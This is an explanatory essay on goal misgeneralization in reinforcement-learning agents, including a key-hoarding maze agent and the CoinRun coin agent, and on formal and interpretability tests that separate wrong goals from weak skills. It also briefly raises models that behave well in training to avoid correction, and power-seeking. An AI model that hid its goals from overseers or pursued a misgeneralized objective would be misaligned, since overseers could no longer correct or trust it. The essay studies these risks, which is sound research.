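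Koch and Langosco avoided the term "inner misalignment" when they first published because many readers associate it with mesa-optimization, and they didn't want anyone to think they had found the first mesa-optimizer. Langosco and colleagues concede in a footnote that the two ideas may coincide if mesa-optimization is defined broadly enough. On the usual definition, either can occur without the other. For example, a mesa-optimizer might have the right objective but pursue it by bad means, like a forecasting system that makes its predictions come true.

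John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, instead defines inner misalignment as what happens when training produces a mesa-optimizer and then stops too early, so that the mesa-optimizer's wrong objective already reduces reward on the training levels. He treats an objective that reduces reward only after the situation changes as a different problem. The cheese agent has this second problem, because going to the corner worked perfectly in training. The key collector is closer to Wentworth's definition, since an agent that fetches keys too eagerly opens its chests a little late even where keys are scarce. To meet the definition, though, it would also have to be a mesa-optimizer.

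One commenter who discussed Miles's video thought the maze failures were really outer misalignment, because the reward alone was not enough to distinguish correct behavior from incorrect behavior. This argument is somewhat persuasive when the cheese is always in the corner, but less so for keys and chests, where the training reward does slightly favor the intended goal. The same commenter thought these games were too simple to produce an optimizer in any stronger sense than a thermostat is one.

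### Why CoinRun is the clearer example

When Koch (posting as jbkjr) and Langosco announced the results in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), Shah was glad someone had finally run the experiments. Shah found it "particularly clear" in CoinRun that the capabilities carried over and the objective didn't.

The CoinRun agent gets past enemies and obstacles but goes to the wrong place, so a single run shows both its skill and its mistake. In keys and chests, the goals of collecting keys and opening chests overlap, because even an agent that pursues only chests needs some keys. Only the pursuit of more keys than it needs is evidence of the wrong goal.

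Still, unlike the CoinRun agent, the keys agent has a proxy that Langosco and colleagues classify as an instrumental goal, meaning a goal that is useful only as a step toward another. The CoinRun proxy depends on the coin always being in the same place during training, whereas the keys agent needs keys to open chests. Most complicated tasks have intermediate steps like this, so a designer can't get rid of such proxies just by moving objects around.

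### Four descriptions of the same hoarding

An agent might collect every key for several reasons. It might value only keys and choose actions because they lead to keys. It might value both keys and chests. It might follow a fixed order, collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests, as the commenter Adam Shimi suggested in 2021. Or it might have no goal, only a habit of moving toward keys. The agent's behavior would differ between these cases, mostly after it collects the last key.

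| Description | While keys remain | After the last key |
|---|---|---|
| Values only keys | Goes from key to key, opening chests by accident | Has nothing left to pursue and opens chests only by accident |
| Values keys and chests | Sometimes takes a nearby chest before a distant key | Heads for the remaining chests |
| Keys first, then chests | Goes for a distant key even when a chest is close | Heads for the remaining chests |
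| Habit of approaching keys | Moves toward keys it sees, and may get stuck behind walls | Drifts, repeats itself or stops |

Shimi asked whether the agent opens the chests when it doesn't get stuck on its inventory. There is no count of how often this happens, but the published descriptions suggest that it usually does, which would be evidence against the idea that the agent values only keys.

The training levels support the same conclusion. The last key on a level earns nothing until the agent takes it to a chest. In the 2025 version, which has three keys and ten chests, the third chest provides a third of the undiscounted return. An agent that stopped caring about chests once no keys were left to collect would miss that reward unless it ran into one of the eight or more shut chests by chance. This would happen often with so many chests around, so the pressure to keep seeking them is weaker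 than the fraction suggests. But an agent that regularly finished its training levels probably had some practice at going to a chest when no keys were left.

This makes it more likely that the agent valued chests in some way, either alongside keys or after them. To tell which, a tester would have to look earlier in the episode. If the agent already has a key, and a chest is two steps away while another key is ten steps away, an agent that values both should usually take the chest first, while one that always puts keys before chests should go to the key.

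Habit is harder to rule out as an explanation, because habits can be combined. A network that approaches keys whenever it sees any, and chests otherwise, would behave exactly like an agent that follows the fixed order. We could not tell whether it had a goal by watching it go to the chests after the last key.

### What the inventory icons show

In some episodes, the agent chased the key icons in its own inventory, which suggests that it values keys. Mistaking the icons for keys it could collect is a capability failure, but an agent that cared only about chests could make the same mistake and still ignore the icons, because it already had enough keys.

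The direction of the error is therefore some evidence about what attracts the agent. But a habit of moving toward anything that looks like a key explains the episodes at least as well as a goal does. A network with that habit could end up pressed against a wall below its own inventory without having any goal.

The agent's persistence through hundreds of futile steps is also weak evidence of how strongly it wanted keys. The agent has no memory, so if it is stuck and the image stays the same, it can't tell that it has already tried and failed. An agent with only a mild preference for keys could get stuck for just as long.

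A simple check would be to move the icons to another corner and see whether the agent follows them. If it still went to the top right, something other than the icons would be drawing it there.

### A formal test for goals

Langosco and colleagues offer a more exact way to decide whether behavior is goal-directed, which they adapted from earlier work by Laurent Orseau. Take a trajectory τ, the record of what happened in one episode, and compare two explanations of it. In one, an agent was pursuing some reward function R. In the other, a device produced the behavior by following a fixed rule d from observations to actions, with no goal involved. Each explanation gets an average over all the goals or rules it allows:

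p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the prior weight of each goal or rule. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in testing is low and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average. The same calculation can rank the candidate goals, since the probability of R given the trajectory τ is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R).

Orseau tried the test in a 20x20 grid, on scripted paths rather than paths from trained agents. Every accessible square was a possible goal. A smaller −log p means a better explanation.

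| Scripted behavior | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, walker goes there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, walker goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Walker moves at random until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, walker goes to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test got all four right. For the walker that goes to the old place, the two values differ by 15.9, so if the logarithms are natural, the agent explanation makes its path about 8 million times as probable as the device explanation does. This check is reassuring but easy, because the script sends the walker by a shortest path to a square already on the list of possible goals.

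Each device could also see only the type of cell directly in front of it, so none could express a rule like "step toward the nearest key". Letting devices see the whole maze would not help much if every rule still had equal weight. With four possible moves and a new image at every step, a random rule would produce a given 20-step path with probability 4^-20, or about one in a trillion. A goal-seeking explanation only has to specify the right square out of 400 and allow for a few mistakes. The test would therefore probably classify a simple key-approaching habit as an agent, even if the network did no search at all. It measures whether a goal summarizes the behavior well, which is all that the term "behavioral objective" requires.

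The team didn't apply the test to keys and chests. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. The definition is also hard to apply to this game because it requires low reward but sets no threshold for "low". An agent that collects every key and then opens every chest in time gets the full undiscounted return. Conversely, a clumsy agent that is looking for chests could earn little reward and still look goal-directed, so the ranking of candidate goals would have to show that its goal was the intended one.

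A cruder version of the comparison would be feasible. The agent would have enough keys for every chest and face a fork with another key on one side and a chest at the same distance on the other. If an agent that values keys would choose the key 90% of the time, and one that values chests would choose the chest 90% of the time, then five key choices in a row would favor the hypothesis that the agent values keys by 9^5, or about 59,000 to 1. This test couldn't distinguish a goal from a habit, because either would lead to the same choice at every fork.

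### Can behavior separate goals from competence?

A more basic objection is that any behavior fits many combinations of goal and competence. On a level with six keys and three chests, an agent that collects all six keys might value keys. Or it might care only about chests but act as though each one took two keys to open, so that it needed all six. The first agent has the wrong goal and the second has a wrong model of the game, but they behave the same way on this level.

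Taken to its limit, the objection implies that no behavior is a capability failure, because for any behavior we can invent a goal that it serves perfectly. For example, the agent stuck at its inventory does very well if its goal is to stand in the top right of the maze.

The usual reply is that researchers can run more experiments and can reasonably prefer simple goals to bizarre ones. For example, they could easily distinguish an agent that wants two keys per chest from one that wants as many keys as possible by testing it with 12 keys and 3 chests. The first should stop at six keys, whereas the second would keep collecting.

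Another experiment would start the agent holding three keys in a maze that contains only three chests. If the agent opened the chests quickly, that would show it can reach and open them. The tester could then add surplus keys to the same maze. If the agent now left the chests until later, an inability to reach them could not explain the delay.

Retraining could also help show whether a hoarding agent already had most of the skill needed to switch to chests. It probably did if it switched after practice on a handful of levels with plentiful keys, and probably didn't if it took about as long as an untrained network. Some agents in the 2025 rebuild handled both kinds of level, which shows that such a network can learn to do so, but not what a given hoarder could already do.

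The distinction matters because the two failures may change differently as models become more capable. Capability failures should become less common, but a model with a wrong goal will pursue it more effectively. Which failure occurs hardly matters in a maze where the worst outcome is an unopened chest. For some systems, however, Mikulik observed that people might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

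### Deception, awareness and the inside of the network

Many worries about inner misalignment concern models that know they are in training and behave well to avoid correction. The key collector provides no evidence about this, because its input is a picture of a maze, with nothing about training or the people who designed the reward. Anyone who watches it in a test level can see that it pursues keys. Langosco and colleagues mention deception and the pursuit of power as dangers from much more advanced systems.

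The agent keeps collecting keys after it has all it can use, whereas an agent that gathers resources as a means to an end should stop at that point. This suggests that its hoarding is not a small case of the resource gathering people fear from a capable agent with a wrong goal, though it might look like one.

Evidence of internal search would have to come from inside the network, and work on CoinRun shows how hard such evidence can be to interpret. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues examined a CoinRun agent and found a feature, a pattern of activity in the network, that appeared to detect coins. The agent also seemed to attribute value to the coin. But when jbkjr and Langosco tested the same published model in levels where the coin had been moved, it ran to the end of the level, as their own agent had, and got the coin only by accident.

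They then applied the same tools to levels with moved coins. No single feature picked out the coin any longer. Several features responded to coins along with buzzsaws or colored ground, and they called the results somewhat inconclusive.

Jacob Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several problems with the analysis. The published model was trained on a slightly different version of CoinRun, so the test levels differed from its training levels even more than the team had realized. The team had also used the altered levels to choose which features to examine, so it might have missed a coin feature that was still present but weaker. And if the coin did contribute less to the value estimate, that could be because the network detected coins less well or because it detected them but gave them less weight.

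The same problems would arise with keys. An agent that hoards keys and one that takes only what it needs might both use a feature that responds to keys in training. A more useful test would vary the number of keys the agent holds and check whether seeing another key still affects its actions once it has enough for every chest.
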